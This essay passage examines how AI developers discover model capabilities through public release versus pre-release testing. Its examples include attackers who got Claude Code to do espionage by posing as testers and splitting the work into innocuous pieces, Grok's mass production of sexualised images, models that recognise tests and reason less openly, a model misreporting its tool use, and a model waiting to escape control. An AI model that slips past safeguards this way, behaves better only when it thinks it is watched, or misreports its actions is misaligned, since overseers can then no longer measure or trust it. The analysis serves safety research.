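In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its AI programming tool, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group working for the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

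The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the operation into small technical jobs that looked harmless one at a time, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Separate software kept track of the overall plan and passed each job to a copy of Claude.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the next step. Claude's reports sometimes listed stolen passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

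Anthropic had some warning. In June 2025 it found an earlier intruder using Claude in a similar way, but with people directing the work throughout. It expected such abilities to improve, but was surprised by how quickly attackers were using them at scale. The later group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools and built the software that connected them to Claude.

It is therefore debatable whether the attackers found a new ability. Claude's individual skills were familiar, but few people had known that it could carry out most of a real espionage operation with so little supervision. The attackers learned this before Anthropic did. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, but by then some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took.

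After the discovery, Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and warning the organisations affected. It then improved its filters for detecting hacking and started building a system to spot automated attacks earlier. The less serious June case was the kind of early warning that supporters of iterative deployment hope for, but it came only about three months before this operation and did not prevent it.

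### Undressed images from Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and the result would appear publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini.

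*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) has the best counts. Between 31 December and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

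The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about three million in total. This estimate is higher partly because it included men and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed another 20,000 or so images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

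The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages could widen that range. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is a central estimate rather than a minimum. The Center also counted some images of children in swimwear as sexualised, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

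Almost all of this was already known. Lawfare recounts that Grok had produced explicit images of people without their consent in August 2024. On 6 May 2025, Maiberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* that users were using Grok to undress women in images. Newcombe, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, credits a Bellingcat researcher with spotting the practice. Grok then began to refuse such requests, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*, but the refusals did not last.

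Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) reports that in August child-safety and civil-society groups also warned xAI that it was one small step from a flood of fake nudes. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that X's own safety staff repeatedly warned managers. A worker on Grok's image generator told the reporters that requests to undress people had been common since the spring and that Grok had complied with about 90% of them. For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three members.

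Public use revealed how many people would use Grok to make sexualized images of women once it was free, easy to use and built into a social network. But the women targeted were the first to learn this. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a picture of herself with her cat on New Year's Eve and found nearly naked versions of it circulating the next day. When she protested, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones.

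On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, and a week later it said that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues note that Grok's separate app and website still allowed sexual images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) found that the service still hosted explicit material. X had published three annual reports on its platform's risks, as European law requires, but Vergnolle found that none had assessed Grok.

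### The cases compared

| Case | What the developer knew | Who made the discovery | How soon | Harm that came first | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning | The model failed most multiplication | Hobbyists and game players | About a month after the API opened | None known | Developers later trained models to reason this way |
| o3 locating photographs | An earlier model could usually name only the city | Ordinary users, perhaps following OpenAI's own example | Within two days | None documented | No clear response |
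| Open mathematical problems | Models did well on problems with known answers | Outside users, among others | Varied | None known | Nothing needed repair |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Some testers had doubts, but no test measured flattery | Users and OpenAI's own monitors | Two days after the full rollout | Bad advice and false reassurance, on an unknown scale | OpenAI restored the old version and added tests |
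| Espionage with Claude Code | An intruder had used Claude with more human direction | Attackers, then Anthropic | Unknown | A handful of successful intrusions | Anthropic banned accounts and improved detection |
| Undressed images from Grok | Staff, journalists and campaigners had warned about it | Abusive users, then journalists | Almost eight months before the flood | Abuse of individual women, then millions of images | X restricted requests, with gaps |

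Only GPT-3's reasoning was clearly a new ability. In photography and mathematics, users found that a known ability was greater than most people had realised. GPT-4o's flattery was a behaviour rather than an ability, and the Grok scandal involved a known ability that far more people could now use. The espionage campaign is hard to classify, because it combined known skills with a new degree of automation. Developers have mostly learned from public use how well their models do things they were already known to do, and what people want to do with them.

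Well-meaning users made the discovery in four of the six cases, and these were also the cases with the least documented harm. Where the first users were malicious, other people suffered before the developer responded, which weakens the hope that harmless users will find a danger first. Early discovery also helps only if the developer keeps acting on it. In Grok's case, journalists and researchers publicly reported what abusive users were doing, but months later xAI still made the tool available to everyone on X.

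People's motives also affect how quickly their discoveries become known. Users who disliked the flattering version of GPT-4o complained, and OpenAI restored the old version within a week. The spies, by contrast, had good reason to hide what they had learned.

### Whether a test could have found them

A tester at xAI could have found Grok's problem in a minute by uploading a photograph and typing the request. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for flattery, and started doing so as soon as the update failed. A developer needs only a set of photographs with known locations to measure o3's skill at working out where a picture was taken. Academic researchers had built such a test for an earlier model by 2024.

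The espionage campaign would have been harder to anticipate. A test on a simulated company network, like the one AISI later used for Mythos Preview, can measure how much of an attack a model will complete by itself, but not whether attackers could persuade it to take part. To find that out, a red team would have had to try the same false identities the attackers used and divide the work into the same innocent-looking pieces.

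GPT-3's reasoning is the strongest example of public release revealing something that testing would probably have missed. Anyone at OpenAI could have tried the prompt, but nobody had a reason to think it would work. People discovered it while playing a game and trying odd things for fun.

This record weakens OpenAI's argument that there is a limit to what it can learn in a laboratory. The limit exists, but in most of these cases developers had not reached it. They either had not run a feasible test or had launched despite a warning.

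However, hindsight makes that judgement too harsh, because it is easy to see which test would have caught a failure once it has happened. Before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI's staff could have listed hundreds of ways an update might go wrong, and flattery would have been just one of them. To judge the company fairly, one would need to know how many equally plausible worries came to nothing and how much work it would have taken to test them all. This objection doesn't apply to Grok, because the warnings described the problem that followed and people had already seen it happen.

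### What the record leaves out

These six cases are well known because people talked about them, so they are not a fair sample of discoveries about AI models. Nobody can use them to calculate what share of abilities the public finds.

The record of discoveries overstates how good the public is at finding capabilities relative to developers, because users who make a striking discovery tend to post it online, while a developer's staff may tell only their colleagues. If OpenAI's testers had found the step-by-step prompt before GPT-3's release, the public might have received a model that was better at arithmetic without hearing of the discovery. Mythos Preview's skill at hacking, which was discovered before release, is famous partly because Anthropic had to explain why it was withholding the model. Incidents during internal use are also more likely to become public when they reach another company's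 computers, as happened at Hugging Face.

The record is also biased in the opposite direction, because criminals and spies have good reason to keep useful discoveries secret. Their discoveries appear in it only if a developer detects them and decides to publish. Anthropic has published several reports on misuse, and a security catalogue lists 37 of Anthropic's labels for threat groups under the company's September 2026 report. A company that monitors or publishes less will appear to have fewer problems. Anthropic also says it can see only how people use Claude, though it suspects that attackers use other companies' models in similar ways. The public has therefore probably made more discoveries than the record contains, and a larger share of them with bad intentions than it suggests.

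In June 2020, a complete list of GPT-3's known abilities would have omitted step-by-step reasoning, though the model in use was already capable of it. Any model today may also have abilities that nobody has found. A year of public use without an alarming discovery is some evidence that a model has no dangerous ability that is easy to find, because many people have tried many things. It is much weaker evidence that the model has no dangerous ability that requires expert knowledge, unusual tools or a question few people would think to ask.

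A developer could estimate how many abilities remain undiscovered with a method from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists mark one catch and see what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose that testers list 20 notable abilities before release, that users later list 30, and that 15 appear on both lists. The testers had found half of the abilities on the users' list, which suggests that they had found about half of all the notable abilities, so the total would be about 40. The two lists together contain 35, so about five remain undiscovered.

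The numbers are invented, and the method assumes that the two groups search independently and that every ability is equally easy to find. In practice, some abilities are harder to find than others, and those that testers struggle to find are often hard for users to find too, so the estimate would probably be too low. The developer would also have to write down its own list before release and publish it afterwards, including discoveries it would prefer not to disclose.

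## How far testing before release can replace many users

Comparisons of what testers and users discover need to account for how many more users there are. A test team might hold 100,000 conversations with a model before release, while the public might hold 100 million in a day. This difference determines which group finds some behaviours, but it hardly matters for others, because a few skilled people will find them sooner than any crowd.

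### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose a model shows a certain behaviour with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent of each other. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in N conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Here (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N conversations pass without it.

Suppose a behaviour appears once in a million conversations. A team that holds 100,000 test conversations has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it. If the public held 100 million conversations a day after release, the behaviour would appear about 100 times daily. To have a 95% chance of seeing it before release, the team would need about 3 million test conversations. Software can write the questions and grade the answers, so a well-funded developer could run that many. For a behaviour that appears once in a billion conversations, the same chance would require about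 3 billion tests, as many conversations as the public would hold in a month.

The same arithmetic limits what a developer can conclude from a test that finds nothing. If n independent trials produce no case, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, describes how specialists apply it to side effects that no patient had in a trial. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

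If 100,000 tests of the AI model turn up no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 3,000 cases a day among 100 million daily conversations. This is an upper limit, and the real number may be zero. The drug safety article warns that using the rule to label side effects can make some look more common than they are.

### What the first report costs

Users may also experience a behaviour without telling anyone. Suppose someone notices and reports each case with probability r. On average, 1/r cases then occur up to and including the first report. If each case does harm h, the expected harm by that point is h/r, which is at least h because r cannot be greater than 1.

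When the harm per case, h, is small, learning from users' complaints is cheap. Suppose a shop's chatbot sometimes misstates the refund rules, each error costs a customer 10 dollars, and one affected customer in 200 complains. The shop learns of the problem after about 200 errors, which together cost its customers 2,000 dollars. If a prominent complaint button raises the complaint rate to one in 20, the total falls to 200 dollars.

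When h is catastrophic, better reporting barely helps, because the first case alone does intolerable damage. The formula also leaves out harm that occurs after a case is reported but before the problem is repaired.

Testing is valuable mainly because it reduces h. If a tester persuades a model to explain how to make nerve gas, nobody makes the gas, so the developer gets the same information with almost no harm. Testing can therefore be the better way to find the worst problems, even if it finds far fewer problems than the public would. This advantage shrinks when the model can act on its own. OpenAI's agents, for example, did real harm when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

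### When it matters more who tries

The formula assumes that every conversation is equally likely to produce the behaviour, which is badly wrong for abilities that need skilled elicitation. Suppose a model can solve a hard problem in virology, but only if someone supplies the right data and corrects its early mistakes. A hundred million people asking for recipes and holiday plans would never see this ability. A virologist who can elicit the solution in one attempt out of 10 has about a 96% chance of seeing it at least once in 30 attempts.

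Persistence matters as well as skill, because a request that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one when repeated. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When they took only each model's single most likely answer, four of the models gave harmful answers to at most 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, up from 1.6%. The other three of these four did so for 18% to 64%.

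Few people would ask the same question 10,000 times by hand, but a short program could do it. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer that asks each question once, with one wording, may therefore conclude that a model always refuses a request when it only usually does.

### Estimating what nobody has found yet

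The rule of three requires someone to name a behaviour before looking for it. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how much remains unfound without naming it, while working on German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. Their method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as roughly the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared exactly once.

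Unlike the fish-counting method, which estimates how many kinds of incident testers have missed, the Good-Turing method estimates how likely the next incident is to be of a new kind. If testers record 1,000 odd incidents and 40 of them are the only examples of their kind, that chance is about 4%. The testers nearly missed those 40 kinds, so they have probably missed others that are about as rare.

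The estimate is not very precise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee that, with 1,000 independent observations, the estimate will fall within about 16 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to 1.6 points. The actual error is often smaller, but even a 1.6-point margin is far too wide to rule out a new danger that appears once in a million conversations.

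Software testers have tried the method on a similar problem. They often use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed a way to estimate how safe software is when a fuzzer has found nothing in, say, a week. It treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew, even though the method assumes independent observations and this fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier successes.

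Human testers' attempts may be far from independent. A red team that finds one jailbreak will often try 50 variations of it. The records then contain many examples of one kind, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

The answer also depends on who is searching. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) presents a method that estimates how likely each expert is to find something new and uses those estimates to decide whom to ask next. A developer could do the same with its testers. If hackers have stopped finding anything new but chemists still find something in every fifth session, it should hire more chemists. But an estimate based on testers' discoveries predicts only what those testers would find if they carried on, not what a teenager or a fraudster would find.

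Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a refined version of the method to language models' knowledge. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the answers against reference works, and counted how often each theorem appeared. GPT-4o named 702 different theorems out of an estimated 1,189 that it could name, so the test revealed about 59% of them.

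Li and colleagues report that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, though their estimates for theorems and diseases range from 19% to 100%, depending on the model and the subject. This is good evidence that even heavy testing can leave much of a model's knowledge unseen. But dangerous abilities are harder to count than theorems, because no reference work lists them. Testers would have to decide, for example, whether forging an invoice and forging a prescription are one ability or two. The estimate also gives harmless unseen abilities the same weight as catastrophic ones.

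### Forecasting from small samples

A developer that knows which behaviour it fears can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to that behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, did this with requests for dangerous information. It measured the probability that a request would work, not just whether it did. A developer can often calculate this probability from the model itself, without waiting for a harmful answer.

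Most requests have a negligible chance of working, so the risk comes mainly from the few most effective ones. Jones and colleagues found that the success rate of the most effective requests rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows. They fitted a line to the ten highest success rates in a small test and extended it to estimate the highest success rates among a much larger number of requests.

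Suppose, for example, that the best request in every 100 draws a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the best in every 1,000 does so once in 10,000 attempts. The success rate has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so its exponent has shrunk by a third. If the exponent shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, the best request in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer that tried each of 1,000 requests once would probably see no harmful answer, but it could forecast that attackers would eventually find a request that works quite often.

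The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how effective the most effective of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of tests, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a model it should hold back.

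A tenfold error may be tolerable when a developer is deciding how much monitoring it needs, but not when one success would be catastrophic. Most of the tests also used a stand-in for real harm, such as the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence about making chlorine gas. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the tests, and real use can involve far more than that. Above all, the method depends on real requests resembling the test requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their approach in response to the model, and that people may use a more capable model in new ways.

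Angell and colleagues describe a more efficient way to estimate how often a model will answer a particular request harmfully. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a case. The results matched those from ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Developers can use this method on their own models, but outside testers usually cannot, because it requires access to a model's internal workings.

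Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, propose a way to estimate how often a model behaves in rare, extreme ways, using only its answers. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, generate variations of them, and repeat. Keeping the most extreme tenth at each of four stages reaches behaviour that occurs for about one original prompt in 10,000. They point out that ordinary automated red-teaming finds where a model fails but not how often, because it searches for unusual prompts. Their method can estimate frequency because it tracks how unusual each stage is.

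Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in some cases needed only 200 answers. But they looked for wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long answers, rather than dangerous behaviour. A mathematical procedure also selected the words in their prompts, producing strings that few users would type. They therefore present their probabilities as a way to compare models, not as forecasts of what will happen after release.

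### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use by building them from users' conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details and the model's last answer, and has the new model answer instead. Other models then search the new answers for bad behaviour, and OpenAI uses the results to estimate how often each kind will occur after release.

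The company tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. Half of its predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate it later measured. For a prediction of 10 cases in 100,000 answers, that range is about 7 to 15 cases.

The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives a more mixed picture. It compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts. Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the usual test. But for GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming that nothing would change,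 and its average score over all 20 was no better. The researchers had also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the results.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their replay system and the real product. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The failure therefore looks fixable, but a developer that relied on the forecast at the time would have greatly underestimated how often the model did this.

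Replay can also reveal behaviour that nobody had listed in advance. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only major new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during the period it studied. An automated search of replayed conversations later found it, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. However, this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to the researchers when they ran the search.

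OpenAI says it cannot expect replay to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. By the formula above, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Replay also covers only the model's next answer, so it cannot show how a user would have responded or how bad behaviour might build up over a long conversation.

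Agents are harder to replay because they act as well as write. If an unreleased agent reruns an old task on live systems, it may delete a file or leak a secret. To test agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools and websites the agent tried to use. This simulator had a copy of the original code and records of how real tools had responded. A third model then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked the code and records.

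Outside testers don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from replaying 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private data. OpenAI warns that conversations people agreed to share may not represent more sensitive uses. The estimates are still close enough for outsiders to check a company's broad statements about common kinds of misbehaviour.

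Replay therefore reduces the need to learn from each new release, but it depends on an earlier release because it reuses questions the public has already asked. Replay also supports OpenAI's premise that lessons from one model carry over to the next, at least for models as similar as those in the GPT-5 series. With it, a developer need not expose the public to every old fault again. With a good test for flattery, OpenAI could probably have used replay to catch the problem with GPT-4o before launch.

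Replay is much weaker at finding new abilities, because people do not ask an old model for things they believe it can't do. Conversations from before o3 would have contained few requests to identify the exact street shown in a photograph. The prompt that improved GPT-3's reasoning would not have appeared in its predecessor's records, because nobody had thought of it.

### Experts, bounties and governments

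Experts can replace a crowd of users by searching deliberately, and they sometimes find things nobody asked them to look for. This happened when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a later model than GPT-5.6. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the set of known browser flaws on which Mythos Preview had done well. OpenAI thought the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 recently published flaws. During that test, Astra discovered two unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

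The result weakens the argument that tests reveal only what their designers expect. OpenAI wanted to measure how well Astra could exploit known weaknesses, and it learned that the model could find new ones in the same software. The test revealed this because it gave the model real software and room to try its own approach, which a multiple-choice exam about browser security could not have done.

Companies also pay bounties to outsiders who find ways around their safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A bounty raises r by giving people a reason to report what they find, and it encourages them to look before harm occurs. But companies may have to compete with other buyers. Previously unknown software flaws can sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, and the head of one testing company said he would be bidding against the Russian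 and North Korean governments.

Governments can contribute secret knowledge about weapons and attacks that a company may lack. They now regularly take part in testing, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company showed the US government the models' capabilities before launch. However, officials who know a lot about weapons may know little about getting the best out of a new model, so they still need time to practise with it.

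If an expert gets a model to do something, that proves the model has the ability, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. If a virologist tries 30 times to get useful help with a weapon and fails every time, the rate of success could still be about 10% per attempt, by the rule of three. The virologist may have good reasons to think the true rate is much lower, but these come from knowledge of virology rather than the number of attempts. For example, the model may have made elementary mistakes each time.

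### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers often have too little time to practise. In July 2026, some told Axios that they were getting much less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Many had to share a single connection and quickly reached its usage limit.

Shortening the test period can greatly weaken even a simple count. If a team holds 2,000 test conversations a day for three weeks and never sees a behaviour, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 7 in 100,000 on the behaviour's rate. After only three days, the limit would be 50 in 100,000. The loss is probably greater for abilities that take skill to elicit. Users took about a month to discover how to make GPT-3 reason step by step, and a team with three days might never have tried it.

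Tests have also become more expensive as models have improved. When every leading model scores 95% on a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that such scores may mean companies are training on the test. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder test in which models would have to exploit unpublished flaws, so its chief executive, Chris Canal, was considering the market price of such flaws.

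Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said several of these problems arise because companies give testers access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess, which makes it hard for them to demand more time.

More time for testing before release would help, and companies could provide it, so a lack of time is a weak argument for learning by public release. A company that gives its testers three days cannot fairly cite the problems they missed as evidence that only the public could have found them.

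### Models that recognise a test

More testing time will not solve the problem if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) describes an early example. When evaluators checked whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter people about their political views, the model replied that it thought they were testing it and asked them to be honest about their intentions. The evaluators admitted that their test had been somewhat clumsy.

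Better-designed tests can be just as easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for mentions of who might be overseeing or grading it.

| Source of the session | GPT-5.2 classed it as a test | The model had reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|
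| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100%, depending on the test | 0.8% to 76%, depending on the test |

The model could recognise almost every traditional test when asked, but in some of them it rarely considered unprompted whether it was being tested. A model that recognises a test also won't necessarily behave better in it. GPT-5.2 could barely distinguish real conversations from replayed ones, which is a strong point in favour of replay.

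If a model does behave better whenever it recognises a test, the earlier calculations can give an upper limit that is far too low. Suppose testers hold 100,000 conversations and see no misbehaviour, but the model recognised 99% of them as tests. Only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use. By the rule of three, the upper limit is then 3 in 1,000, which is 100 times what the testers would calculate if they did not know the model had recognised the tests. At 100 million conversations a day, the limit rises from 3,000 cases to 300,000.

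This had become a practical problem by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that Astra mentioned that it might be in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research tested Astra before release and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI's system card for Astra also lists the model's awareness of testing as a limitation of the results.

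A model may also recognise tests without saying so. Transformer notes that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did, so it may be aware of tests more often than its written reasoning suggests. This affects replay too, because OpenAI's graders often detect deception by reading what the model wrote while it was thinking. They will miss some misbehaviour if models stop writing such thoughts down or learn to disguise them.

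### Where real use has the advantage

Public use has a clear advantage over testing when a behaviour is rare, each case does little harm, and ordinary people will notice and complain, as with mistaken refund advice. Public use also has an advantage when people's habits change, or when they ask a new model for things nobody asked of the old one. Better tests can reduce these advantages, but only public use can show how people's behaviour will change.

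Models that recognise tests also strengthen the case for learning from real use. If a model misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real, its developer will probably first see the misbehaviour in real use, where it can do harm. A developer can accept that risk with flattery but not with sabotage of a power station. To catch sabotage, it would do better to make its tests harder to distinguish from real use.

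Other limits apply to every method, including public release. If a model's written reasoning no longer reveals its intentions, the developer cannot learn them from that reasoning after release either, however many conversations it collects. If only a specialist can recognise a dangerous answer, millions of ordinary users may see such answers without reporting any. A model that waits for a rare opportunity to escape control could behave well for years in tests, with partners and in public.

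Testers cannot establish by counting failures alone that a model is safe enough when a single failure would be a catastrophe. At 100 million conversations a day, a model has about 36.5 billion a year. To show with 95% confidence that they should expect less than one catastrophic case a year, testers would need about 110 billion test conversations with no catastrophic cases. The test conversations would also have to represent real use, including use by the most skilled attackers.

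A developer therefore needs other evidence about the worst dangers, such as proof that the model lacks a skill an attack would require, or that its safeguards have withstood determined experts' attempts to break them. Tests can supply much of this evidence before public release. But tests of capable agents can themselves cause harm, and Axios reports that some evaluators want outside testing to begin while a model is still in training.

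## Whether steps are small and whether danger waits for release

Evaluators who want to start testing a model during training believe it may already be dangerous by then. If they are right, defenders of learning by public release are wrong to assume that a new ability can do little damage until the public has it. Defenders also assume that each model goes only a little further than the last, so that lessons from the old model still apply to the new one. How safe that assumption is depends partly on how fast models are improving.

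### How quickly lessons go out of date

METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed human experts on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the time horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

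If the horizon doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d).

| Time since people studied the old model | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and researchers finish studying how people used one only after two more have come out. The newest model can then complete tasks about three times as long as the one they studied. If the company releases a model every six months, the newest can complete tasks ten times as long. What the researchers learned about fraudsters' goals may still hold, but a safeguard that checks each action separately may fail for a model that works all day, even if it worked well for one that stopped after 20 minutes.

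The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in its figures for how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

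Two releases that each double the time horizon may also differ greatly in how much the models have improved, because the increase in difficulty varies from one doubling to the next. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

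Progress also varies between kinds of work. METR's November tests included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

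In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR's trend greatly overstates what models can do in practice. He compared estimates based on the trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. For the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

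Ordinary users may therefore experience smaller steps than METR's trend suggests. That possibility is less reassuring for hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack worked, so developers can train models to hack much as they train them to program.

### How a smooth average hides a jump

GPT-3's skill at arithmetic appeared abruptly, and an average score can hide such a jump. Suppose a test covers 100 skills, and each release raises the success rate on five of them from 10% to 90%. The average rises by only 4 percentage points per release, which looks gradual. But if an attacker needs one of those five skills, the attacker's chance of success has risen ninefold.

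Performance on long tasks can jump in this way even when the underlying skills improve steadily. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of completing a 20-step attack from about 1% to about 36%. Mythos Preview built attacks for 157 flaws, compared with 15 for its predecessor, and this effect may explain part of the increase.

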